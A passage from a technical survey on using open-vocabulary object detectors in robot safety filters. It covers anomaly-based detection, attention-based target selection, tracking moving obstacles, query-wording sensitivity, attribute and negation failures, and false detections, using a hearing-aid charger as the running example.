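AnomNOVIC's 88.2% and YOLO-World's 27.8% measure different tasks, because YOLO-World also had to name the objects correctly. On that same task, AnomNOVIC scored 61% to 67%, more than twice as high as YOLO-World. For a robot that only has to keep clear of objects, 88.2% is the relevant figure. AnomNOVIC's score drops to 50% or less when it also has to name objects without a list. This is good evidence for separating the two jobs, since a system that needed a correct name before protecting an object would fail to protect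 many objects it had already found.

Allgeuer and colleagues also photographed 48 rarer objects, such as a carabiner and an audio amplifier. AnomNOVIC found and correctly named up to 82.6% of them, compared with 14.2% for YOLOE. YOLOE's prompt-free mode picks names from a built-in list of 4,585 tags, and it produced many confident false detections. AnomNOVIC's correct answers included "audio amplifier" and "electronic voltmeter". A property table could link both names to electronics, which is encouraging for the charger. Allgeuer and colleagues also had a language model rate, for each of the 43,000 nouns, how likely the robot was to encounter such an object in its laboratory. A manufacturer could probably use the same approach to mark every noun as electronic or not before selling the robot.

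The comparison favours AnomNOVIC because it had trained on thousands of pictures of the table used in the test, while the other detectors had never seen that table. On a second set of images, in which some familiar objects stayed on the table during both training and testing, the best baseline, OWLv2, scored 42.9%, while AnomNOVIC with a list scored 64% to 73%.

The method needs a known workspace, which is a serious limit in a home. Somebody would have to clear the counter before the robot took its training pictures, and anything left there would become part of the background. If the charger was in its usual place, the system could learn to ignore the object that most needs protection. Allgeuer and colleagues got the method to work with a moving camera inside an aeroplane fuselage, including from new viewpoints, but they showed only example images, and a fuselage changes much less from day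 to day than a kitchen.

Size and colour also affect detection. The autoencoder works on images 224 pixels wide, in which a typical test object is about 14 pixels across. The rebuilt image is poor at revealing grey and white objects, which would include many chargers. The mask finds these well but tends to merge neighbouring objects. Merging hardly matters when the robot only has to avoid the objects, but a classifier given a crop of a charger joined to a mug can return only one noun for both.

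AnomNOVIC takes about 500 milliseconds per image, during which a cup moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm. The versions that scored highest on rare objects also run a segmenter to refine the boxes, so they take longer. The autoencoder takes only about 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, so a redesigned system could perhaps send boxes to the safety filter well before the names are ready.

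### Treating everything except the target as an obstacle

A robot that kept clear of every object could never pick anything up, so the filter has to make an exception for the object the robot is reaching for. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, KNOWS, that identifies this object from information inside the VLA that controls the arm, without using a separate model to name it.

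A VLA contains many attention heads, small units that determine how strongly each part of the network's output draws on each part of its input. Park and colleagues measured all the heads in $\pi_{0.5}$ over four episodes and found a few that consistently focused on the object the arm was about to approach. KNOWS uses the best one. For each object $i$, it adds up the attention on that object over recent frames and divides by the area the object covers in the image:

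$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t a_{i,t}}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the attention on the object in frame $t$ and $a_{i,t}$ is its area in pixels. A sponge that covers 600 pixels and gets 12% of the attention scores higher than a kettle that covers 6,000 pixels and gets 30%. Without dividing by area, large objects would score higher just because they are large.

If the leading object is far enough ahead of the runner-up, KNOWS treats it as the target and builds barriers around everything else. If the gap is too small, it treats every object as an obstacle. This default is sensible, but it doesn't help when the wrong object leads by a wide enough margin. If the head focuses on the charger while the arm is supposed to fetch the sponge, KNOWS removes the charger's barrier.

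Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, which groups its tasks into four suites. They added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds during the task. Their baseline, modelled on AEGIS, gets the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a collision.

| Suite | Obstacle | Fixed-obstacle baseline | KNOWS |
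|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Static, near the target | 61.0% | 53.0% |
| Spatial | Static, in the arm's path | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Spatial | Moving | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | Static, near the target | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Object | Static, in the arm's path | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Object | Moving | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | Static, near the target | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Goal | Static, in the arm's path | 36.5% | 52.0% |
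| Goal | Moving | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | Static, near the target | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Long | Static, in the arm's path | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Long | Moving | 18.5% | 34.5% |

KNOWS was better in all four suites when the obstacle moved, averaging 56% against 26%. With static obstacles it was worse in six of the eight comparisons, averaging 57% against 59%. Several of those differences are small enough to be chance, but the 18.5-point gap on long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path is too large for that. KNOWS completed fewer of those tasks, as expected from a filter that avoids more objects, but it also had collisions in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the baseline. The additional collisions probably came from errors in locating objects or identifying the target, since the baseline had perfect information about its obstacle.

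In 80 long episodes, Park and colleagues found that low attention on the correct object early in a task was a good predictor of failure. This is some evidence that the attention signal is weakest when the policy is already performing poorly, so the filter may be most likely to misjudge the target in those episodes.

KNOWS also depends on its training data, because it can treat an object as an obstacle only if its detector finds it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned that detector, a version of YOLOE, to segment the movable objects in these simulated scenes. A charger unlike any of the training objects might get no mask, and then the filter would not build a barrier around it. AnomNOVIC's approach is better suited to strange objects and KNOWS's to moving ones, and nobody seems to have combined them.

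### Old detections

KNOWS does well with moving obstacles because it updates their positions at every control step. Its filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just inside the 50 available when a robot updates its commands 20 times a second. A cup moving at half a metre per second travels about 2.5 cm in one step. Segmenting the image takes 19 milliseconds, converting depth readings into positions takes 9, working out the target takes 9, and solving the quadratic program takes 11. Reading the attention head takes less than 1 because the VLA has already done most of the computation.

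That figure comes from a workstation with two large graphics cards. In *Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy*, Basit and Shafique (2026) ran the small version of YOLO-World on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power robot computer. They requested 8 detections per second but got 4.74 while the robot was navigating. At that rate, the cup moves more than 10 cm between detections. In the lowest-power mode, at about 1.5 detections per second, it moves 34 cm.

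A robot can partly avoid the problem by detecting an object once and then following it with a method that needs less computation. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, fit an ellipsoid to the hazard at the start with a VLM and a detector, as in AEGIS, which takes about 1.6 seconds. Their system then moves the ellipsoid with the object using optical flow, which follows small patches of the image from frame to frame. Each update takes 3.1 milliseconds on a laptop CPU.

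In simulated episodes where the hazard slid 30 cm at 5 cm per second, collision rates were:

| How the filter located the hazard | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Repeated detection | 30.1% |
| Optical flow | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and motion from the simulator | 18.4% |

The version with optical flow had a better prompt than the two above it. With the same prompt as those two, it still had collisions in only 23% to 25% of episodes when it updated at least once a second.

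Surprisingly, repeated detection was no better than never updating. To avoid jumping to a different object, the software accepted a new box only if it was within 5 cm of the last accepted position, so it rejected correct boxes once the hazard had moved farther than that. Re-detection also made results worse when the hazard stood still, because the fitted shape changed slightly each time. KNOWS avoids this by keeping each object's original shape and updating only its centre. The results therefore count against one way of using repeated detections, but not against frequent detection in general.

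An error of a few centimetres can remove most of the filter's benefit. In a separate test, the filter kept 82% of its benefit when the hazard was moved 2.5 cm away from a fixed ellipsoid, but only 28% when it was moved 5 cm. Someone wiping the counter could easily slide the charger far enough to make the robot's estimate useless within a second.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's system also shows the risk of naming first. In 6 of 624 episodes, the VLM produced a plausible but wrong name, and the filter put a barrier around the wrong object for the whole episode. Such errors were rare, but a robot that kept clear of every object would still have had a barrier around the real hazard.

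### Which names can arrive late

Naming an object takes longer than locating it. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, classifying a hazard took 6 to 51 seconds, averaging 20, and the slower answers usually came after the robot had acted. Whether the delay matters depends on what the robot does while it waits.

| Rule | Before the name arrives | Cost of a late name |
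|---|---|---|
| Don't hit fragile things | The robot keeps clear of everything | None |
| Sponges may be pushed aside | The robot goes around the sponge | A detour |
| Fetch the hearing-aid charger | The robot waits | A delay |
| Don't carry liquids over electronics | The cup may already be above the charger | Possibly a spill |

Naming an object late is harmless when the robot's default behaviour is at least as strict as the rule for that object. In the first three rows, the name either changes nothing or lifts a restriction. In the last row, it adds a restriction, so the charger is unprotected until the robot names it.

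A robot can sometimes make up for the delay by planning for it. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, did this for a delivery drone. A fast check compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful flights. If it finds nothing similar, the drone uses a language model to assess whether the scene is dangerous. While it waits for the result, it flies only where it can still reach all its emergency landing areas. In 500 simulated scenarios with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing area the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios.

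The method needs a reliable upper limit on the delay. In Sinha and colleagues' timing tests, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason through an answer, far longer than the 1.5 seconds in the simulation. A kitchen arm can wait more easily than a drone because it can hold a cup still for 19 seconds, provided it stops gently enough not to spill. In the tests on a real drone, the fast check relied on scene descriptions from OWL-ViT, so an object missing from OWL-ViT's query list probably wouldn't have made a scene look unusual.

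### Water over the charger

The main objection to naming objects second is that a robot can't tell from geometry that it must not carry water over a charger. A collision filter lets a cup of water pass over electronics, as it often did in Brunke and colleagues' laptop test.

Supporters can answer by making the default stricter. Whenever the robot carries an open container of liquid, it could treat every unnamed object as electronic and stay out of the space above it. The robot would then take a detour around an object it couldn't name instead of risking a spill on it. It would still need to recognise that it was carrying liquid, but checking the object in its own gripper is easier than identifying everything on the counter.

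However, the robot may run out of space. Suppose a counter measures 2 m by 60 cm and holds 20 objects, each 10 cm across. With a 10 cm margin on every side, each object's column covers 0.09 square metres. The 20 columns total 1.8 square metres, but the counter has only 1.2. Some columns would overlap, but there might still be no route left for the cup. To open a route, the robot would need the objects' names, so that it could establish that it may carry water over the chopping board and the sponge.

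Using names to relax a rule makes wrong names more dangerous. If the classifier calls the charger a "coaster", the robot removes a column that was protecting it. A designer could reduce this risk by setting a low score threshold for names that add a restriction and a high one for names that remove it. This would make the robot slower but seems clearly better than a single threshold.

Keeping clear of everything can also stop a robot from doing its job. In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) argue that a home robot that never touched anything couldn't reach past the first row of items in a pantry. They simulated an arm moving among 4 to 40 bottles, where no bottle was allowed to tilt more than 15°. With a standard avoidance method, the arm stayed safe but often stopped short of the goal when the bottles were close together. With their own filter, which learned from simulated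 contact how far the arm could push a bottle, the arm reached the goal safely more often. When it failed, the worst tilt averaged 18° to 19°, compared with 46° to 68° for an arm that simply pushed through.

Every bottle in that test was the same size and shape, and the filter had trained on similar bottles. In a real pantry, a push that is fine for a tin of beans could spill an open jug. A robot working in clutter can't put off naming objects for long, because deciding what it may touch requires some knowledge of what each thing is.

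### Reference images in place of names

A safety rule can sometimes refer to an object or situation by picture instead of by name. Kapoor and colleagues, whose monitor compares camera images with reference images, call this approach Embedding Temporal Logic. It keeps operators such as "always", but each atomic proposition now compares embeddings that a pretrained network computes from the images. The proposition is true at time $t$ if

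$$\min_{g} \, d(z_t, z_g) \leq \epsilon$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current camera image, $z_g$ is the embedding of reference image $g$, $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. One of their example rules is to always avoid states that resemble fire. For the charger, the owner could photograph a cup held above it and have the robot avoid anything that looks similar.

Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to set the threshold with a guarantee. For each of $n$ recorded demonstrations, they take the frames in which the proposition was really true and record the largest distance among them. They sort these $n$ distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with

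$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil$$

With 19 demonstrations and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18. In a new demonstration of the same kind, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of catching every frame in which the proposition is true. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the method needs at least nine demonstrations, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$.

In a simple driving simulation, the calibrated threshold raised recall for "reach the goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For "stay away from this area", the kind of rule the charger needs, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92, so calibration didn't help there. On five recordings of real robot arms, the method's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a VLM with 2 billion parameters. That VLM is small and old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would fare against a current one.

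The guarantee covers only new situations that resemble the demonstrations, so it no longer applies if the owner moves the charger to another counter or changes the lighting. The embedding also describes the whole image, and the charger is a small part of it, so a cup above the charger may have almost the same embedding as a cup above a soap dish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the network separates the relevant concepts, and that people find its propositions hard to interpret. An owner can read "do not carry liquids over electronics" in the settings and check whether the rule is right, but checking a folder of photos and a distance of 0.409 is much harder.

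*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) describes a less drastic change that keeps the detector but replaces the phrase with a demonstration. A person handles an object in front of a camera, and the system uses the video to label its own training images and train a small detector for that object. These detectors were faster and more accurate than large text-prompted models on the objects in the task, and a robot learned to sort unfamiliar objects after one demonstration. This could suit the charger well, because its owner could show it to the robot without having to find words the detector understands. It would not help with belongings that the owner never thinks to show.

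## How much the wording of a query changes what is found

An owner who wants the robot to protect the hearing-aid charger might call it a "charger" or a "charging case", and a language model that turns the request into a query might pick a third phrase. The detector should find the same object with any of these phrases. The owner might also add a condition, as in "the charger next to the stove" or "a full cup", and the detector should then report only objects that meet it. Detectors vary widely in how well they handle equivalent phrases, and most handle added conditions badly.

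### Equivalent names

*LexiDet-OVD* tested four detectors on 800 COCO images and 1,000 LVIS images, using 30 classes from each dataset. Each class had about six wordings on COCO and about four on LVIS, all meant to be equivalent, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". The detectors searched for a class only in images that contained it, and *LexiDet-OVD* calculated AP50 separately for each wording. The last column of the table shows the average gap when only two wordings per class are drawn at random.

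| Detector | Dataset | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Gap, best to worst | Gap with two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | COCO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 23.4 | 9.5 |
| OWL-ViT | COCO | 62.6 | 47.9 | 67.7 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| OWLv2 | COCO | 78.7 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| YOLO-World | COCO | 75.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Grounding DINO | LVIS | 51.6 | 35.0 | 64.9 | 29.9 | 16.8 |
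| OWL-ViT | LVIS | 39.8 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| OWLv2 | LVIS | 71.6 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| YOLO-World | LVIS | 49.7 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 13.0 | 7.1 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are about equally accurate on COCO with an average wording, but the gap in accuracy between wordings is more than three times as large for Grounding DINO. A designer who compared only their average scores would miss this difference.

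The full gap somewhat exaggerates the difference one household would notice, because it compares the best of several phrases with the worst and grows as the study adds phrases. The last column is closer to a case in which the owner picks one phrase and a language model picks another. In that column, the choice of phrase makes little difference on average for OWLv2, but a difference of about 17 points for Grounding DINO on LVIS.

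Two raters independently checked whether the wordings were equivalent, and their agreement was no better than chance. After they resolved their disagreements, 306 of the 313 wordings remained and the gaps barely changed. With only the wordings that both raters approved from the start, OWL-ViT's gap on COCO fell from 19.8 to 7.7, partly because fewer wordings were left. Grounding DINO's gap stayed at 22.4, so its sensitivity to wording doesn't come from a few odd phrases.

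The averages also obscure large differences between wordings for particular objects, several of them electronic. OWLv2 was the steadiest detector overall, but its AP50 for laptops on COCO varied by 24 points with the wording. YOLO-World's varied by 21 points for mobile phones, and OWL-ViT's by 48 for televisions. These figures are rough, since each rests on 34 to 40 images, but the differences are large enough to matter for a rule about liquids and electronics.

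It is hard to guess which phrase will work. Plurals lowered OWL-ViT's average on COCO from 62.3 to 46.9, which is a problem because people naturally write rules in the plural ("keep drinks away from chargers"). Putting the object's name into "a photo of a ..." and similar templates raised OWL-ViT's score to 66.2, but on LVIS the photo template cut Grounding DINO's score from 62.3 to 35.5.

A monitor runs at a single threshold, so a small change in score can determine whether it detects an object. OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for the first query and 0.087 for the second. At a threshold of 0.10, a monitor that has to keep the arm away from people would detect this person only if the designer had typed "person" rather than "human". This kind of failure can leave AP50 unchanged, because AP50 uses the scores only to rank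 the boxes. The gaps in the table may therefore understate the risk that a monitor will fail.

Wording also affects OWLv2's scores. For one dining table, it proposed the same box under three wordings, but the score was above 0.10 only for "dining tables".

### Robot images and "a photo of"

COCO and LVIS consist mostly of photos from the web. Nwankwo and colleagues built Pro-Bench from more than 13,000 images taken by robots or with robot cameras. People had outlined about 74,500 objects in these images. Each object has a query that an operator might type, such as "a tunnel ventilation fan on the ceiling". The researchers shortened each query to a category label ("ventilation fan") and, separately, lengthened the original by adding "a photo of" to the front.

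The short label worked best for 10 of the 16 detector configurations, the "photo" version for five, and the operator's own phrase for one, the largest YOLOE. The differences were often small. For example, the large version of OWLv2 had an average precision between 0.540 and 0.569 across the three wordings, at an overlap of one half.

SAM 3 scored 0.440 with short labels and 0.417 with the operators' phrases, but only 0.044 once "a photo of" was added. A likely reason is that SAM 3 does not support complex text queries or phrases that identify an object by its relation to others, limits that Carion and colleagues list in its model card. *SAM3-I* (2025) describes an extension that accepts fuller instructions. An owner is unlikely to type "a photo of", but an engineer might well have the software add it to every query because it helped CLIP. If the engineer later replaced a CLIP-based detector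 with SAM 3 and left that line of code in place, the monitor could lose most of its safety vocabulary without any error message.

A version of SAM 3 with a smaller text encoder fell only from 0.696 to 0.541 with the same change. This suggests that the problem is mainly in how the original processes text, though it is odd that the smaller version scored so much higher than the original before the change.

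Two wordings can have the same average score and still find different objects. Nwankwo and colleagues therefore also measure how often a detector finds the same object under every wording, which they call prompt-consistent recall:

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{k} r_i^{(k)}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the detector finds object $i$ under wording $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only if the detector finds the object under every wording, so a charger found under two of three wordings scores 0. The measure excludes any rewording that no longer picks out the same object.

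The light version of SAM 3 scored 0.847, the large OWLv2 0.482, the larger YOLO-World 0.089 and the original SAM 3 0.024. When SAM 3 found an object under all wordings, its boxes overlapped almost perfectly, so the wording affected whether it found the object, not where it put the box. The score can never exceed the detector's recall under its worst wording, so a detector that misses most objects whatever the phrase also scores low. OWLv2's 0.482 probably reflects misses unrelated to wording as well as sensitivity to wording, since its average precision barely changed between the three forms.

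The images come from tunnels, mines, construction sites, forests, streets, offices and laboratories, and none come from homes. Offices and laboratories have tables, clutter and electronics, so the results should carry over to homes to some extent, but nobody has measured prompt-consistent recall on a kitchen counter.

### Colours and materials

Many safety rules depend on what an object is made of. A robot may put a ceramic cup in the microwave but not a metal one, and it should grip a glass jug more carefully than a plastic one.

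In *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (2024), Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues tested whether detectors could use fine details in a description. They gave each detector one true description of an object and five false ones. In the easiest test, the false descriptions belonged to other objects. In the hardest, they differed from the true one in a single attribute, such as "a lamp with a white velvet shade" for a lamp with a white plastic shade. A detection counted as wrong if a false description got the highest score.

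All the detectors did far worse on the hardest test than on the easiest. The large OWLv2 fell from 63.2 to 25.4 in average precision, and Detic, the best on the easiest test, fell from 69.7 to 11.5. With only two false descriptions, OWLv2 scored 53.3 when they differed from the true one in colour, 36.9 for material, 23.3 for pattern and 12.2 for transparency. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that web captions often mention colours but rarely mention transparency, so the models had little chance to learn about it.

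*DSAA* (2026) traces the problem to the category word, which outweighs the attributes in the query. This can happen in detectors that score a region against each word. Suppose the query is "metal cup" and the region contains a ceramic cup, which scores 0.9 for "cup" and 0.2 for "metal". With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor records a metal cup whether the software uses the average score, 0.55, or the highest, 0.9.

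*SL-Ground* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes Grounding DINO so that it turns each description into a single vector instead of scoring the words separately. After further training for Bianchi and colleagues' benchmark, the changed model averaged 61.6 across the eight tests, compared with 33.5 for the original Grounding DINO and 54.0 for DSAA, the best earlier method. Current methods can therefore get much better at attributes. But before that training, SL-Ground averaged only 18.0, so scoring whole descriptions doesn't help much by itself.

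The extra training can also make a detector worse at detecting other objects. When Li and colleagues trained SL-Ground to tell car models apart, its score on ordinary COCO objects fell from 48.8 to 30.5. If a manufacturer trained a detector to tell metal from ceramic, the detector might become worse at finding cups.

### "Without" and "not"

Safety rules often involve negation, such as a cup without a lid or a knife that isn't in its block, but detectors tend to ignore it. In *What "Not" to Detect*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) show Grounding DINO returning the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". They trace this partly to training data, since negation words make up about 0.08% of the text in one widely used image-text dataset, and partly to the models processing "not" separately from the word it modifies.

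Their remedy is to merge the two words into one vector and give "not" twice the weight. For "not lying", the new vector is

$$\bar{t} = \frac{2\,t_{\text{not}} + t_{\text{lying}}}{3}$$

They combined this with training on about 91,000 captions containing negation. On a set of negated queries, Grounding DINO's false-positive rate, which reflects how often it fails to reject a description that matches nothing in the image, fell from 63.2% to 44.1%. This is a real improvement, but a monitor that is wrong this often about lids would be of little use. Qwen-2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, scored slightly below the unmodified Grounding DINO on the stricter of their two accuracy measures, so a larger model of that generation didn't solve the problem.

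A robot designer can mostly avoid negated queries. Temporal logic has a symbol for "not", so the detector can search for "cup" and "lid" separately, and the monitor can treat the cup as open if no lid is on it. Errors also tend to be safer this way, because if the detector misses the lid, the robot handles a closed cup as carefully as an open one.

### "Open", "on" and "full"

An object's state is harder to handle this way, because "full" isn't a separate object that a detector can locate. The cup rule depends on the cup's state, since the proposition *liquid* is true only if the cup has something in it.

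The best evidence on object states comes from VLMs. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) used 404 pairs of frames from videos of everyday activities. Each pair shows the same object in different states, such as a door slightly open and fully open, or a bucket with different amounts of water. For each pair, the model had to choose the right description for each image, the right image for each description, and the right description of what had changed. The model passed a pair only if all five answers were correct, which would happen by chance 1.56% of the time.

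GPT-4o gave all five correct answers for 10.89% of pairs, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, did so for 5.45%. The other open-weight models scored close to chance. GPT-4o did better on positions such as open and closed (17.4%) than on functions such as on and off (5.6%). Requiring five correct answers is a strict test, but GPT-4o also chose the right description for a single image only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

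These models are now old, and current ones are probably much better, but the way they failed may still be useful to designers. In most errors, the model gave the same answer for both images, such as "an open cabinet" twice. Ukai and colleagues then compared Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in that answer between the two images and matched each description to the image where the model was more confident in it. This got both descriptions right for 73.76% of pairs, so the model had usually detected the difference but set the threshold between the two states in the wrong place. A robot that has watched the same cabinet all day could compare its frames with one another instead of judging each frame alone.

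For liquid, the robot could assume that any cup it carries upright is full, which is simpler than improving the query. It would take some unnecessary detours with empty cups, but it would not have to detect liquid from camera images, which is unreliable. An arm that can sense the weight in its gripper could also check whether the cup is full.

### Places and purposes

An owner with two chargers might ask the robot to protect "the charger next to the stove". Pro-Bench includes a query that also identifies an object by its location, "a tunnel exit door ahead of the sandy path". The large OWLv2 drew a tight box around the correct door, while YOLO-World drew a box around much of the tunnel. A keep-out zone that covered as much of a kitchen could stop the robot from working at all.

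Queries about purpose can fail completely. Nwankwo and colleagues asked for "an object suitable for sensor calibration" in an image where the calibration target was in plain view, and none of the four models they show for this image produced a valid detection. This is a single example, but it matters because the most natural safety rules are often about purpose or vulnerability, such as "anything that water would ruin". The detectors have learned to match names and appearances, and vulnerability to water is often not visible.

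The query "electronic device" would cover the charger without naming it, but it may miss some devices. In *LexiDet-OVD*, OWLv2's average on COCO fell from 78.7 to 29.9 when the query was a broader term, such as "vehicle" for "bicycle". Much of that drop came from the scoring rather than the detector, because a correctly detected bus was counted as a false bicycle. The test therefore doesn't measure how many devices the query "electronic device" would miss. Until someone measures that, it seems safer to search for specific names and use a property table to link them to electronics.

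### Choosing a phrase by testing it

The most direct remedy is to try several phrases on labelled pictures and keep the one that works best. In *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning*, Islam and Miller (2026) did this with SAM 3 on 13 image sets, including kitchen objects and indoor scenes. They wrote five phrasings for each class: its name, a synonym, a broader term, the name with an added description, and a short account of its appearance. They tried each phrasing at seven thresholds.

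The phrase that worked could be hard to predict without labelled images. In microscope images, SAM 3 found cell nuclei when prompted with "bright spots" but almost none when prompted with "nucleus". Islam and Miller chose the best phrasing using the same labels they scored it on, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

A home robot checking whether it can detect the charger could try several phrases instead of one. The test needs pictures of the rest of the kitchen as well as the charger, because "white box" might match the charger every time but also match the bread bin.

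The software should then store the exact phrase that passed, or the vector computed from it, so that an owner can rename the charger in the settings without changing what the detector looks for. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) reports that even small edits to some class names noticeably lowered the accuracy of one system built on SAM 3. Its method adjusts the text vectors in advance and stores them, so the text encoder doesn't run while the robot is operating.

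### Combining several wordings

A robot that can't test phrases could use several at once. *LexiDet-OVD* compared four ways of merging the results, all of which start by grouping boxes that overlap by at least half. The simplest keeps the box with the highest score in each group. A second averages the boxes and their scores. A third, Prompt Consensus, also rewards agreement between wordings:

$$s = 0.5\,m + 0.5\,u$$

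where $m$ is the mean score of the boxes in the group and $u$ is the share of wordings that produced one. The fourth adds estimates of how reliable each type of wording is.

Prompt Consensus gives the person at the food truck a combined score of 0.57, from a mean of 0.143 and a share of 1, when "person" and "human" are the only wordings. If only "person" had produced a box, the score would have been 0.35. Both scores are well above the old threshold of 0.10, but so is the score of almost any box that either wording proposes, however weak, so a designer who adopts this method has to set a new threshold.

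No method was best for every detector and dataset. On LVIS, Prompt Consensus raised Grounding DINO's average from 51.6 to 56.6 and OWL-ViT's from 39.8 to 43.3, but it lowered OWLv2's from 71.6 to 69.2, and the other three methods also lowered OWLv2's score. Combining phrases seems to help a detector that is sensitive to wording by limiting the effect of a poorly chosen phrase, while a less sensitive detector gains little and makes extra errors. Even for Grounding DINO, no method came close to the 64.9 achieved by the best single wording, so testing phrases to find the best one is better than combining them where possible.

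The study ran each detector once per wording, which multiplies the computing time. OWL-ViT and OWLv2 could avoid most of the extra computing time because they can compare one set of image vectors with many phrases. Grounding DINO, which benefits most from combining the results, would need the separate runs because phrases in the same list affect one another.

### Adding broader and related names

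A language model can supply the extra phrases. *SANEval* (2026), a test for image generators, uses one to expand each object name into synonyms and broader terms before a YOLOE detector searches for them, so "albatross" becomes "albatross", "seabird" and "large bird". For a safety monitor, this is reasonable when the broader term has the same safety properties. Treating a phone charger as a "small electronic device" still keeps water away from it. Expansion is riskier when a name lifts a restriction. If the monitor allows water on a coaster, expanding "coaster" to "flat object" could also allow it on a tablet computer.

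Another approach, SHiNe, builds the hierarchy of names into the detector's text vectors in advance, so the detector still runs only once. *LexiDet-OVD* tested it with Detic on LVIS and found no significant change in accuracy with the standard names (60.3 with the hierarchy and 60.5 without). With four wordings per class, the gap between the best and worst wording narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points. Only eight of the 30 classes had a hierarchy, and in those the gap shrank by about 6 points, though the uncertainty was wide. This is modest evidence that hierarchies make a detector less sensitive to wording, at least for rare classes.

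### Rules from residents and language models

Residents will write rules in their own words, and those words will often be poor queries. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that deals with this problem for written regulations, including the US food safety code. GUARDEN checks photographs and doesn't control a robot, but its first step is much like the one a home robot needs. A language model breaks each rule into atomic propositions, each describing either the state of one object or a relation between two. SAM 3 then searches for the objects, and separate software works out the relations from the objects' positions and depth.

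According to Kim and colleagues, a rule's words can fail as a query because they are too abstract for the detector or because they are jargon or newly coined. When SAM 3's confidence is below 0.8, a VLM looks at the image and proposes a substitute phrase, SAM 3 searches again with that phrase, and the VLM checks whether the result is the object in the rule. The system saves successful substitutes for next time. Removing this substitution step lowered the F1 score by 16.5%, and removing the relations lowered it by 30.1%.

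A home robot could use the same loop to turn "my hearing-aid thing" into a phrase that lets the detector find the hearing-aid charger. But confidence should also be low when the charger isn't in the room, and the VLM may then keep proposing phrases until one matches something else. Saving the new phrase makes this problem worse. If "white plastic box" finds the charger on Monday and someone then moves the charger to the other end of the counter, the robot may protect a box of plasters on Tuesday. It would be safer to run the loop once, when the owner adds the rule and can point to the charger.

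Language models, by contrast, tend to write queries that describe too much. Asked to identify a hazard, a model may produce "an open white charging case next to the kettle", which contains a state, a colour and a relation as well as a name. The VLM in Pätzold and colleagues' system is designed to write descriptions of up to ten words, which suits some detectors but could be a poor match for SAM 3. CORE avoids most of the problem because its VLM writes expressions such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign), so SAM 3 receives only a short name and ordinary software handles the relation. Brunke and colleagues' filter also computes "above" from geometry.

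The same division would work for a rule such as "don't carry open drinks over my hearing-aid charger". The detector would search for "cup", "lid" and whichever phrase for the charger had passed the robot's test. The robot would use geometry to determine whether the cup is over the charger and whether the lid is on the cup, and it would assume that the cup was full. The owner's sentence would stay in the settings as written. If no phrase for the charger passed the test, the robot should tell the owner so when the rule is added.

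## How often detectors report objects that are not there

A phrase that reliably finds the hearing-aid charger may also match a soap dish when the charger is in another room. This error matters more in a safety monitor than in most other uses of a detector. The monitor's rules may cover a hundred kinds of hazard, from knives to medicines, and it searches for all of them in every frame, although only a few are on the counter at any time. Nearly all of its searches are therefore for absent objects, so even a low error rate produces many false reports.

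### A hundred searches per frame

In *LexiDet-OVD*'s pilot, OWL-ViT searched COCO images only for classes that were absent from them. At a threshold of 0.10, it returned at least one box in 649 of 17,947 searches (3.6%).

At that rate, a monitor with 100 absent hazards on its query list would get an average of 3.6 false reports per frame. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

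$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^{100} \approx 0.97$$

If the list also named five hazards that were on the counter and the detector found them all, about two in five of its reports would still be wrong.

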